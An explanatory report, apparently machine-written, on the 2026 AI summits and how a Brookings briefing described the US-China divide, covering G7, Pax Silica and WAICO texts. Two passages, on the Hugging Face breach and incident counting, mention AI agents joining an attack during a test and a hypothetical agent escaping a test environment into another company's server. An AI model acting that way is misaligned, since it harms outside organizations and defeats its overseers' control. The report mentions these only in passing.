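# The US-China divide at the 2026 AI summits, and the Brookings briefing that described it

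## What the Brookings briefing says and how it was made

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, is a policy briefing that the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published on 11 August 2026. It covers the international meetings on artificial intelligence that governments and UN bodies held over about six weeks in June and July. According to the title, the United States and China are divided over how the world should govern AI, and the divide has grown. The second claim is harder to support because it requires a comparison with an earlier period.

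Four of the meetings matter most for the comparison:

- On 15-17 June the leaders of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, met in Évian, France. Their guests included executives of companies that build frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models existing at a given time.
- On 25-26 June the US State Department hosted a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries, begun in December 2025, that cooperates on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. A country joins by signing a nonbinding text, the Pax Silica Declaration. At the summit 35 governments also signed a separate text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (the AI Opportunity statement, for short).
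- On 6-7 July the UN Global Dialogue, a forum on AI governance open to all 193 member states, met for the first time, in Geneva. The UN scientific panel, 40 experts who assess evidence on AI for the UN, presented its first report there.
- On 17-20 July China hosted the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which takes place in Shanghai every July. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body founded on China's initiative.

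### The authors and their forum

Five people signed the briefing. Brooke Tanner is a research analyst at Brookings, and Andrea Renda is a senior researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. The other three are former officials. According to their Brookings profiles, Cameron F. Kerry was general counsel and acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce, Elham Tabassi was chief AI advisor at the US standards agency NIST, and Andrew Wyckoff directed science and technology policy at the OECD, a policy organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Their inside knowledge of Western technology diplomacy helps more when they explain what role an American executive order leaves for NIST than when they discuss Chinese intentions.

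They wrote the briefing for the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), a series of closed discussions that Brookings and CEPS set up in 2019. According to Brookings (2021), it began as a transatlantic dialogue among Canada, the EU, the UK and the US, and later added Australia, Japan and Singapore. Officials from all seven meet there with people from industry, universities and civil society. China is not among the seven and has not been a usual subject. Brookings describes fifteen FCAI dialogues between October 2022 and March 2026, on topics such as the energy demand of data centers, national AI strategies in Africa and the work of AI safety institutes, and none of the descriptions mentions China.

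Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, a 2021 report by the people who run the forum, argued for cooperation "based on commonly agreed democratic principles". According to Columbia Business School's *CITI Fellows Program*, Kerry and FCAI colleagues also hold that global governance will need to be "distributed, networked, and iterative". Both views are reasons to be skeptical of WAICO, a new intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai, whatever its founding agreement says. They don't make the briefing's description of WAICO wrong, but they may help explain why the briefing calls it "alternative", while the Chinese officials it cites present it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation.

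### A guide from before the meeting, a summary from after it

An editor's note explains that participants received a background guide before the FCAI dialogue of 23 July 2026. For the published text, the authors added a summary of what people said that day.

The briefing combines passages written at different times, and some are out of date. An introductory paragraph describes China as still preparing to host WAIC, while a later passage reports the 29 signatures. The briefing also lists a ministerial statement and two initiatives as "expected" from the 23-25 July meetings of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum to which both the United States and China belong. Those meetings had ended more than two weeks before publication. Somebody did update other passages, since the text mentions EU transparency rules that took effect on 2 August. The questions for the participants to discuss are also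 still there. For events in the second half of July, the briefing is therefore more useful as a pointer to documents than as a record.

Tanner and colleagues draw three trends from the summer. The first is that company leaders now join heads of government in discussions, both at Évian and in a new commission launched by the UN's telecommunications agency with partners. The commission pairs chief executives with presidents and prime ministers. The second is that the UN's forum on AI is making progress, and its members will meet again in May 2027, this time in New York. The third, and the only one that bears directly on the title, is that China, they write, has "ambitions" to set up an "alternative institutional structure" for governing AI.

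Only the title uses the word "widening" or refers to a US-China "divide". In the text, "divide" means the gap between countries that have AI, or internet access at all, and countries that don't. The text does present the US and China as leading two camps. The guide covers the Shanghai meetings and the American initiatives in separate, consecutive parts, and one of its questions for participants is how Pax Silica differs from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. In the discussion, several people flagged a risk that Pax Silica and WAICO together would "deepen bipolar framing of the governance conversation". Speakers also said that distrust between Washington and Beijing constrains cooperation, and that the two countries may split over standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. These passages describe existing conditions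 or risks, and none compares how far apart the two countries were in 2025 and 2026.

Some of the summary suggests a shallower divide. Participants saw forums and expert reports converging on AI risks, though that is not quite the same as the two governments converging. More relevantly, they noted that Chinese AI law includes risk categories from the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk), and that Chinese companies talk about artificial general intelligence much as American ones do. Speakers also described WAICO as "more of an optics exercise", and several asked what Pax Silica has to offer without a public roadmap. If both bodies have so little substance, their existence is, for now, weak evidence of a deep split.

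### What anonymous remarks can establish

The dialogue followed the Chatham House rule, named after a London think tank. Chatham House says participants may use what they hear but may not disclose who said it, which organization that person belongs to, or who else was in the room. The rule is meant to encourage candor. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide for events at an American research institute, explains that groups learn more under the rule than they would on the record.

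Remarks of this kind can show what some well-placed people think, including views that an official would not state in public. The summary reports, for example, that many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance about continued access to American frontier models. A foreign ministry is unlikely to announce this, but readers can look for evidence of it in public events.

Readers can't tell from unattributed remarks how widespread a view is, or how much the speaker knew. "Several participants" might be three officials from three governments or three employees of one company. Because the rule hides affiliations, readers can't allow for a speaker's interests, and nobody outside the room can ask the speaker for evidence. Imprecise remarks can also get through. In the summary, one participant refers to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, "by OpenAI researchers testing prerelease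 models". That wording attributes the breach to the researchers, but the evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had joined in the attack during a test.

Readers can verify some of the remarks without trusting the speaker. For example, they can check the speakers' claim that WAICO had no Western and few African participants against the list of signatories. They have no comparable record for the prediction that the two countries "may split" on standards.

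Tanner and colleagues disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are "general, unrestricted donors" to Brookings, and they state that no donation influenced their findings. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026) lists Amazon's contributions from July 2024 to June 2025 as between $500,000 and $999,999. A separate contributor update from Brookings (2026) puts Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, in the same range. The donors have a stake in the subject. Executives of Google DeepMind and Meta were at Évian, and executives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft sit on the new commission that the briefing describes. There is no obvious sign of their influence in the text, which includes a complaint that outsiders see too little of how frontier laboratories manage risk internally.

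### Five things that "divide" could mean

Testing the title requires a definition of "divide" that can be measured at two different dates. Contrasting visions are not enough, because commentators were already describing them a year earlier. In July 2025, the US and China released AI action plans within days of each other. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* found "fundamentally different visions of AI's role in the world" and wrote of a divide that went deeper than policy. But an analysis of the same two plans in Just Security found growing convergence in three core aspects of AI policy.

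At least five more concrete meanings are available.

1. Who attends. Does each government go to the meetings that the other hosts or leads, and whom does it send? A minister one year and a working-level adviser the next would count as a change.
2. Which texts each government signs. One can count the texts that carry both names, and then look at what those texts ask of the signatories.
3. Rival institutions. Does each country lead a standing body that leaves the other out? The two bodies at issue are young. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organization at WAIC in July 2025, as Gizmodo's *The U.S. May Change Strategy in Its Battle With China* reported at the time, and Pax Silica dates from that December.
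4. Access to technology. Can companies and governments still obtain chips and models from either side? Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, matter a good deal here, because a government can't easily take them back. Participants in the FCAI dialogue suggested that China has delivered capacity-building (helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI) more through such releases than through diplomatic commitments.
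5. Direct contact. Do officials of the two countries talk to each other about AI, how often, and at what level? President Trump paid a state visit to China on 13-15 May 2026, the first by an American president in nine years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with putting AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. In September the two governments announced official talks on AI risks, the US-China AI Dialogue.

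There's no reason for the five to change together, and in 2026 they didn't. Trump visited Beijing six weeks before the Pax Silica summit and two months before WAICO was founded, so the US and Chinese governments were talking more while each was building up its own organization.

### The four summits before the summer

Signatures have the clearest baseline for comparison because governments held four global AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, each with a different host, and the lists of who endorsed what are public.

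| Summit | Text | United States | China | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | Yes | No | 10 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes | No | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | No | Yes | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union |
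| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists both China and the United States. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, from the most capable frontier AI models. The countries resolved to identify such risks together and to keep meeting. Even at this high point of agreement, they did not bind themselves to any common rule, and the text allows that their approaches may differ with national circumstances.

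Six months later, China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign its agreements. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts with their signatories, and the United States is on each of them. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the declaration and to an annex on the science of AI safety. The declaration refers to protecting and promoting "democratic values", which may explain why China did not sign it. That is a weaker explanation for the ministers' statement, which was backed by 27 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and dealt largely with thresholds for severe risk, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the hosts noted that Chinese officials, academics and companies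 took part in person, and The Independent reported that China joined the talks but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including at least one from China, made separate safety commitments at the summit.

The positions reversed in Paris, where China signed the summit's statement and the United States and Britain declined, as DW (2025) reported. Vice President JD Vance objected to "excessive regulation", which the administration thought would deter innovation, and warned other leaders against working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI. Britain gave the "national interest" as its reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Its refusal had nothing to do with any quarrel between Washington and Beijing, so a missing signature can simply mean that a government dislikes the text. China Daily (2025) cited analysts who thought that America's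 absence from the statement made President Xi Jinping's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant to developing AI "for good and for all".

Then, in New Delhi, both signed again. Published counts of the signatories differ. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave 86 countries and two international organizations on the day the declaration came out, and Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the combined total of 88. A copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 because it adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The United States, China and Britain appear on both official lists.

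The US and China both signed at the first and last of the four summits. Only one of them signed at each of the two in between, a different one each time. This record does not show a steady drift apart, and the two governments last signed together only four months before the meeting in Évian. Tanner and colleagues mention the Paris summit once, for the French practice of inviting business leaders, and do not mention the New Delhi summit.

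One shouldn't make too much of the reunion, however, because the New Delhi Declaration requires very little of anyone. Its signatories mostly "take note" of initiatives that it calls voluntary. On security, it endorses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation, language much closer to what Vance had asked for in Paris than to the warnings of 2023. The word "risk" occurs more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration but never in the New Delhi one, which is probably part of the reason so many governments, including the American one, could sign it.

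## The G7 summit in Évian

China has never belonged to the G7. The members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The French Foreign Ministry's *G7* (2026) dates the group to 1975, when France proposed it in response to the first oil crisis. China's absence from Évian on 15-17 June 2026 therefore does not show that China and the United States had moved further apart. The summit is better evidence of how Washington deals with its allies on AI, and of how far those allies want a policy that leaves China out.

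France did talk to China that month, but about global economic imbalances rather than AI. The G7, its partner countries and China held a video conference on the subject on 11 June. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) called it the first in over 20 years and said he expected China to take part as that work moved towards the G20. On AI, he described a planned platform for cooperation "between a number of democracies", which would set common standards and help to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. He didn't name any regimes, but it's hard to see how China would qualify to join.

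France also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries. They took part in at least half of the sessions and endorsed some of the statements, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026). Brazil and Kenya were among the founders of WAICO a month later, so attending the summit evidently didn't commit a country to the American side.

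### Lunch with the AI companies

On the last day, the leaders and their guests had a working lunch with the heads of about a dozen AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by KSAT, also lists Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and the heads of Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain). *Évian 2026* (2026), a brief from the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, adds Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Pratyush Kumar of the Indian company Sarvam AI. Neither source lists a Chinese company.

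Tanner and colleagues call the invitations "unprecedented", which is a little too strong. Kirton (2026) points out in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that G7 leaders had already held a formal session with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, also under a French president. The 2026 session was new in that it covered only AI.

The official theme was the safe, rapid and effective deployment of AI, but a US order to Anthropic overshadowed it. The previous Friday, 12 June, the US government had told the company to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took them offline. Macron said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognized the danger of such models, but called the response "strictly nationalist". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that it would be a mistake for countries to learn nothing from the disruption, according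 to Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks*. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected foreign countries or companies use the restricted models. A Reuters story in Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, links the scheme to stronger cyber defenses against rivals such as China.

The open dispute at Évian was between the United States and its allies. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees the guest list as part of that dispute because every G7 country had a company at the summit and none of the other six wanted to depend on American models.

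China came up mostly as a competitor. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said he had told the leaders that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the first, meaning it should push China out of second place. Amodei and Hassabis reportedly favored closer coordination among democracies and tighter export controls on China. Altman's proposal sounds broader. He called for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing" and impartial analysis of risks, but in the same speech he wanted "the citizens of the free world" to make the rules. The published quotations don't make clear whether his forum would admit China.

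### What the leaders agreed in writing

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counts 182 commitments in them. According to Macron's list, the statements cover subjects including cancer, Ebola, migrant smuggling and critical minerals, but none is devoted to frontier AI.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has a single paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks further with supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify good practices, "as appropriate". These requests set no rules for AI companies. Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders mention the risk of "technology leakage" and complain about non-market policies,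 without naming China.

The other text is a call for a safer digital space for minors, which all five partner countries supported. Here the G7 leaders are more specific about what companies should do:

- Digital services should be safe by design and private by default, with age checks and parental controls.
- Chatbots should have protective default settings for children and teenagers.
- Providers should keep improving the technical means of telling synthetic content from authentic content.
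- Platforms must detect and remove child sexual abuse material. The leaders call the ban on it, which covers AI-generated material, a "non-negotiable principle" in developing and deploying AI.

The leaders asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation welcomed the call but titled its response *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*.

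The Brookings briefing credits the leaders with more than they agreed to in this text. Tanner and colleagues list among the commitments a move from isolated national rules toward a "harmonized, interoperable framework among advanced economies". The call contains no such pledge, and on age checks it defers to "respective jurisdictions, national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The underlying principles, which ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted in May, also allow each jurisdiction its own approach. Almost the same phrase about harmonization appears in the Policy Center for the New South's brief, published five weeks before the Brookings one, so both may have taken it from a common source. Bitter also overreads the call. He writes that the leaders agreed on "common standards" for assessing AI models, which sounds like a joint testing regime. The leaders said only that research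 and policy benefit from such standards for measuring effects on minors' safety.

The text on frontier AI may be thin partly because every member had to agree to it. Chatham House sees Évian as showing how little the G7 can do while Trump represents the United States. The digital ministers had faced a similar problem on 29 May, when the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the Americans, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). Their declaration discusses energy supply and efficiency at length but never mentions climate change.

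### What companies report under the Hiroshima process

The G7 already had a scheme for advanced AI before this summit. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process during its 2023 presidency, and the process produced a code of conduct for developers. Under the reporting framework that followed, companies can volunteer to answer a questionnaire about how they apply the code, including how they assess and reduce risks. The OECD publishes the answers on its website.

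Participation in the framework has grown slowly. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports 19 organizations in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 in the round published on 2 October 2026 under version 2.0. Each round included seven Japanese organizations, so the entire net increase came from outside Japan.

The newer round follows a revision that came out around the May ministerial meeting. Speakers at the FCAI dialogue said that the updated framework draws on additional data sources. In their declaration, G7 ministers (2026) commended the revision and called the framework a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making companies' risk assessments and reports more consistent. That description is generous, because companies report on themselves. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* notes a disclaimer on the framework's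 website that taking part is not an endorsement of a company's practices, and recommends a council of outside experts and other stakeholders to review the submissions.

Less than three weeks after the ministers praised the framework, the leaders left it out of their texts. Neither the growth statement nor the call on minors refers to it, and Tanner and colleagues found no reference in any of the leaders' texts. The omission is more likely due to how little the leaders wrote about frontier AI of any kind than to an American veto. The United States had joined in the ministers' praise, and the framework reappeared in the G7's own work in October.

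### Why incident counts are hard to compare

Participants in the FCAI dialogue discussed incident reports, which are supposed to show what went wrong, whereas company reports describe what developers intend to do about risk. They considered two models for incident reporting: the OECD's incident taxonomy and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The taxonomy is a common set of categories for describing incidents, and some of the people working on the Hiroshima framework want companies to adopt it. SB 53's public reporting provisions cover four categories of risk and draw on both a state report on frontier AI and the international AI safety report.

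Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and gets into another company's server, and engineers stop it before it takes anything. A regulator would record no incidents if it counts only actual harm, one if it includes near misses, and perhaps two if it counts each affected organization. The Hugging Face attack is a real example of this difficulty, because most people would call it a single incident however many agents took part. A country with ten times as many reported incidents as its neighbor may have more dangerous AI, or it may just have a lower threshold and a legal duty to report.

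A shared taxonomy solves only part of this, because two governments can use identical labels and still disagree about how serious an event must be before a company has to report it, or how soon the company must do so. California and New York have coordinated their definitions for this reason, according to the participants. Any channel for Washington and Beijing to warn each other of AI incidents would also need an agreed definition of an incident.

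### The standards offer

At Évian, Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with "the international democratic community", and Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, analyzed the companies' proposal two weeks later in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He considers the offer self-serving, since companies profit from having one set of rules for a large market, but he would accept it if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable.

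Wheeler's case depends on the difference between technical and behavioral standards. Industry usually writes technical standards, which specify how things work, such as how AI agents exchange messages. Behavioral standards would govern how companies treat everyone else. They might require a company that controls models and computing power to let outside developers connect to them and to submit to audits. He argues that if the G7 stopped at technical standards, the companies would get their uniform market and governments would only appear to have acted.

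Wheeler cites financial regulation as a model for enforcement. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them risks a blacklisting that hurts it in financial markets. National regulators enforce the Basel III capital rules for banks. (The Basel Committee dates from 1974, and only the Basel III rules came after the 2008 crisis. Wheeler mistakenly says the G7 created the committee after the crisis.) China belongs to both the task force and the committee, which Wheeler doesn't discuss. A US-led organization of democracies could discipline American and European companies and still have no power over Chinese ones, whose open-weight models are available almost everywhere.

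One argument for voluntary standards is that governments are more likely to accept them. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models that expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so a binding scheme would probably have lost the support of the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. Voluntary standards are also quicker to revise when the technology changes, and a company may report a failure more candidly if it won't be fined. There is some evidence that G7 members act on nonbinding promises. Kirton puts members' compliance with their AI and quantum commitments at 74%, and at 91% for the broader set of digital commitments from the 2025 summit, with the United States at 84%.

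Those figures measure whether governments keep their promises, however, and a government can easily keep a promise to hold further discussions. They don't show that a company will delay a profitable model to comply with a voluntary standard. Wheeler has the better argument on that question, though he doesn't propose a way to overcome the American objection to binding rules.

### From Évian to the Paris Call

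Macron had said ministers would meet in September to finish work on the democracies' platform. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers, including the American representative, met online to discuss frontier AI. In a statement afterwards, the French chair called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and listed the Hiroshima framework among the existing tools. The chair also raised the option of a dedicated high-level group, but the ministers did not decide to create one.

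A larger meeting followed in Paris on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), from Paraguay, describes it as a continuation of the contacts made at Évian. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, as did the US treasury secretary and executives of seven companies. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites both the Hiroshima process and the Évian meeting. Developers promise to disclose known risks, admit qualified independent evaluators and build ways to shut their systems down. Governments promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, and both promise better early warning of serious incidents. These commitments are far more concrete than anything the leaders wrote in June, though they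 are still only promises. ABC Color does not list China among the governments attending, but the call is open to new signatories.

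## The Pax Silica summit in Washington and access to American models

Eight days after the G7 summit in Évian ended, the US State Department opened the second Pax Silica summit at the US Institute of Peace in Washington. Pax Silica is the nearest American counterpart to China's WAICO, and one of its aims is to make members less dependent on Chinese suppliers. The American order that had overshadowed the lunch in Évian still barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The US was asking delegates to build on American technology two weeks after they had learned how abruptly Washington could withdraw it.

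### One declaration and many side agreements

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its Declaration. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, encourages partnerships on "strategic stacks", the layers of technology that AI depends on, from minerals and energy through chips and data networks to frontier models and applications. The signatories also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", protect investment from overcapacity and dumping, and cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technology. The Declaration doesn't mention China, but China is clearly the target, because Western governments often make these complaints about Chinese trade policy.

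In a sentence that became important in June, the Declaration's signatories write that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of advances behind the AI economy. They don't guarantee access, and the text doesn't define a trusted partner.

*The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean's essay for the Washington think tank ORF America, describes a hub-and-spoke model in which the United States supplements the shared Declaration with separate bilateral agreements. These let it draw on whatever each partner does best, such as refining minerals or making chips. Japan is an early example. It signed a bilateral statement with the United States before the first summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, the two governments welcomed their recent memorandums on critical minerals,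 shipbuilding, and science and technology.

A partner can also take part through a side agreement without signing the Declaration. In January, Taiwanese and American representatives signed a joint statement endorsing the Declaration's principles, as Taipei Times (2026) reported. Other governments take part as affiliates or observers. According to Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026), Estonia became an observer on 25 June and signed the summit's text on AI the same day.

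According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026), Pax Silica was always more about AI than about semiconductors, a word that occurs only once in the Declaration, and it appears to be the "front-end" of an effort to promote the American technology stack. If so, its partners are customers as well as suppliers, and Washington has a reason to care how they regulate AI. This could explain why a supply-chain group issued a statement on AI regulation.

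The most developed project is in the Philippines. In April the State Department announced plans for a 4,000-acre industrial zone in the Luzon Economic Corridor. In May the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said that the US had asked for the zone to operate under American law, and that the Philippine government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, replied that the US wanted legal certainty for investors and had not sought diplomatic immunity.

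### What happened on 25 and 26 June

Helberg chaired the summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, also took part, and company representatives joined some sessions, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau opened the meeting with a speech arguing that advanced chips, AI infrastructure and other critical technologies must remain in the hands of trusted partners, Focus Taiwan reported in *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

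Helberg then announced several ventures, which Jewish Insider described in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Foundry School, a partnership with Stanford University, will develop an advanced manufacturing curriculum for institutions in member countries. Kazakhstan, which also belongs to WAICO, plans an economic security zone with the United States to protect mineral supplies. He also announced a shipping platform, Pax Pass. The United States, Israel and the United Arab Emirates held their first three-way economic dialogue alongside the summit.

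Helberg presents this kind of meeting as an achievement in itself. In February he told Jewish Insider that Pax Silica was the first framework to get Israel and Qatar to sign the same document, which he took as evidence that governments will put shared supply chains ahead of ideology. This is fair evidence of the group's reach, but governments hostile to each other can easily sign the same text when it commits them to so little.

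### Why the membership counts differ

Published counts of the Declaration's signatories range from 22 to 25, and some writers add Taiwan. Nearly all of the difference comes from when the count was made and whether it includes the EU. The European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had signed on behalf of the EU, so the EU is a signatory alongside member states such as Germany and Greece that signed for themselves.

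| Date | New signatories | Countries | Countries plus the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | The seven founders | 7 | – |
| January to May 2026 | Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates | 14 | – |
| Announced on 25 June | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama, the EU | 22 | 23 |
| After the summit | El Salvador | 23 | 24 |
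| 31 July | Italy | 24 | 25 |

On the first day of the summit, Helberg said that nine new parties had brought the total to 22. That total is correct only if the EU is left out, although it was one of the nine. A day later the State Department listed ten newcomers, as MLex reported in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The tenth was El Salvador. Tanner and colleagues therefore count 24 signatories, including the EU, as does The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from an American technology think tank, puts the total at 25 by August, after Italy joined. Bean's "24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan" matches the August count, except that he includes Taiwan because of its separate statement.

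By any of these methods, the group more than tripled in size in under eight months, though a government has to do almost nothing to join.

### The AI Opportunity statement, clause by clause

The figure of 35 is for the AI Opportunity statement, a separate text that governments could sign without joining Pax Silica. The two are easy to confuse. Estonia's foreign ministry called the document it signed the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", although Estonia had become only an observer of Pax Silica. The version of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has a short preamble and three clauses.

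In the first clause, on "pro-innovation regulation", the signatories support policies that advance innovation and investment and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and citizens can test, deploy and scale AI. MLex summarizes this as a commitment to growth over strict regulation, which goes further than the text. The signatories don't promise to repeal a law or to refrain from passing one, and they want AI systems to be "secure and trusted", a phrase that a government could easily use to justify new rules. Estonia signed while remaining subject to the EU's AI Act, one of the most detailed AI laws in the world.

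The second clause covers cooperation on supply chains. It lists energy infrastructure, critical minerals, skilled workers and semiconductors as areas for joint research. It ends with the most distinctive idea in the statement, that the signatories will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries, though a promise to explore opportunities is a very weak commitment. Such a stack would bundle chips, data centers, networks, models and applications into one package, so that a buyer need not assemble parts from rival suppliers. The word "our" implies a shared product, but the statement doesn't specify what each country would contribute or how they would divide the sales. Since American companies make most of the leading chips and models in such a package, many signatories would probably be supplying components or buying the result.

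In the third clause, the governments say they want venture funding and research partnerships to cross borders more easily. They also intend to help companies invest in data centers, expand access to computing power and develop both open and closed models. The clause doesn't include a sum of money, a fund or a target, and it doesn't promise anyone access to a particular model.

The statement binds no one, because it only says what the governments desire, aim, plan, seek and endeavor to do, and it sets no deadline, reporting duty or procedure for withdrawing. It names no country. It uses the word "trusted" six times without defining it, and never uses "safety" or "risk". Apart from "trusted", it contains little that Beijing would obviously have to reject, since China also promotes AI for growth and supports open models. The statement is therefore better evidence of which countries Washington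 is gathering around it than of a disagreement over substance.

### The Pax Pass pilot in Panama

Pax Pass has the clearest design of the projects. According to The National, Helberg described it as a platform for partners that ship valuable AI components through Panama, with cargo verification, an AI risk assessment and pre-approved expedited processing. A shipment of chips, for example, would carry a digital record of its origin and handlers, and customs officers could clear it faster if the record was in order. Tanner and colleagues add that the platform will connect to the tracking systems that customs authorities, port operators and shippers already use.

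The pilot starts with Panama's ports and customs authorities. According to Bean, a second phase would cover several larger economies, including India, and some countries outside the group, such as Indonesia. He points out that real-time tracking could help governments enforce export controls on minerals and AI chips. A system that speeds up trade among partners could also make it harder to divert goods to China, and Washington might value that more than the faster trade.

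On 1 July the State Department published a notice inviting applications for funding. Tanner and colleagues report that the department expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, using money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. At the summit Helberg spoke of a $50 million American commitment. Bean's figure of $50 billion seems to be a slip, since it is a thousand times Helberg's.

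### Opportunity or restriction

Helberg defended the program by telling the summit that governments should stop approaching AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and see it mainly as an opportunity. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) quotes his prediction that the future belongs to "who builds first and builds the most capacity", regardless of who regulates first. He argues that innovation, investment and technological leadership are the surest way to broad prosperity, and that no country can build trusted AI systems and secure supply chains alone. In response to suspicions that Washington serves only itself, he cites Israel and the United Arab Emirates, which he says have used American technology to build strong sectors of their own.

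This argument is strong for countries that lack computing power, since careful rules don't supply electricity or chips, but it is less convincing as a guide to dangerous capabilities. Helberg said he viewed danger "in a practical way", as a matter of threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. He described a careful approach to releasing the most advanced models so that friends would not come under attack, which is itself an argument for restriction in some cases.

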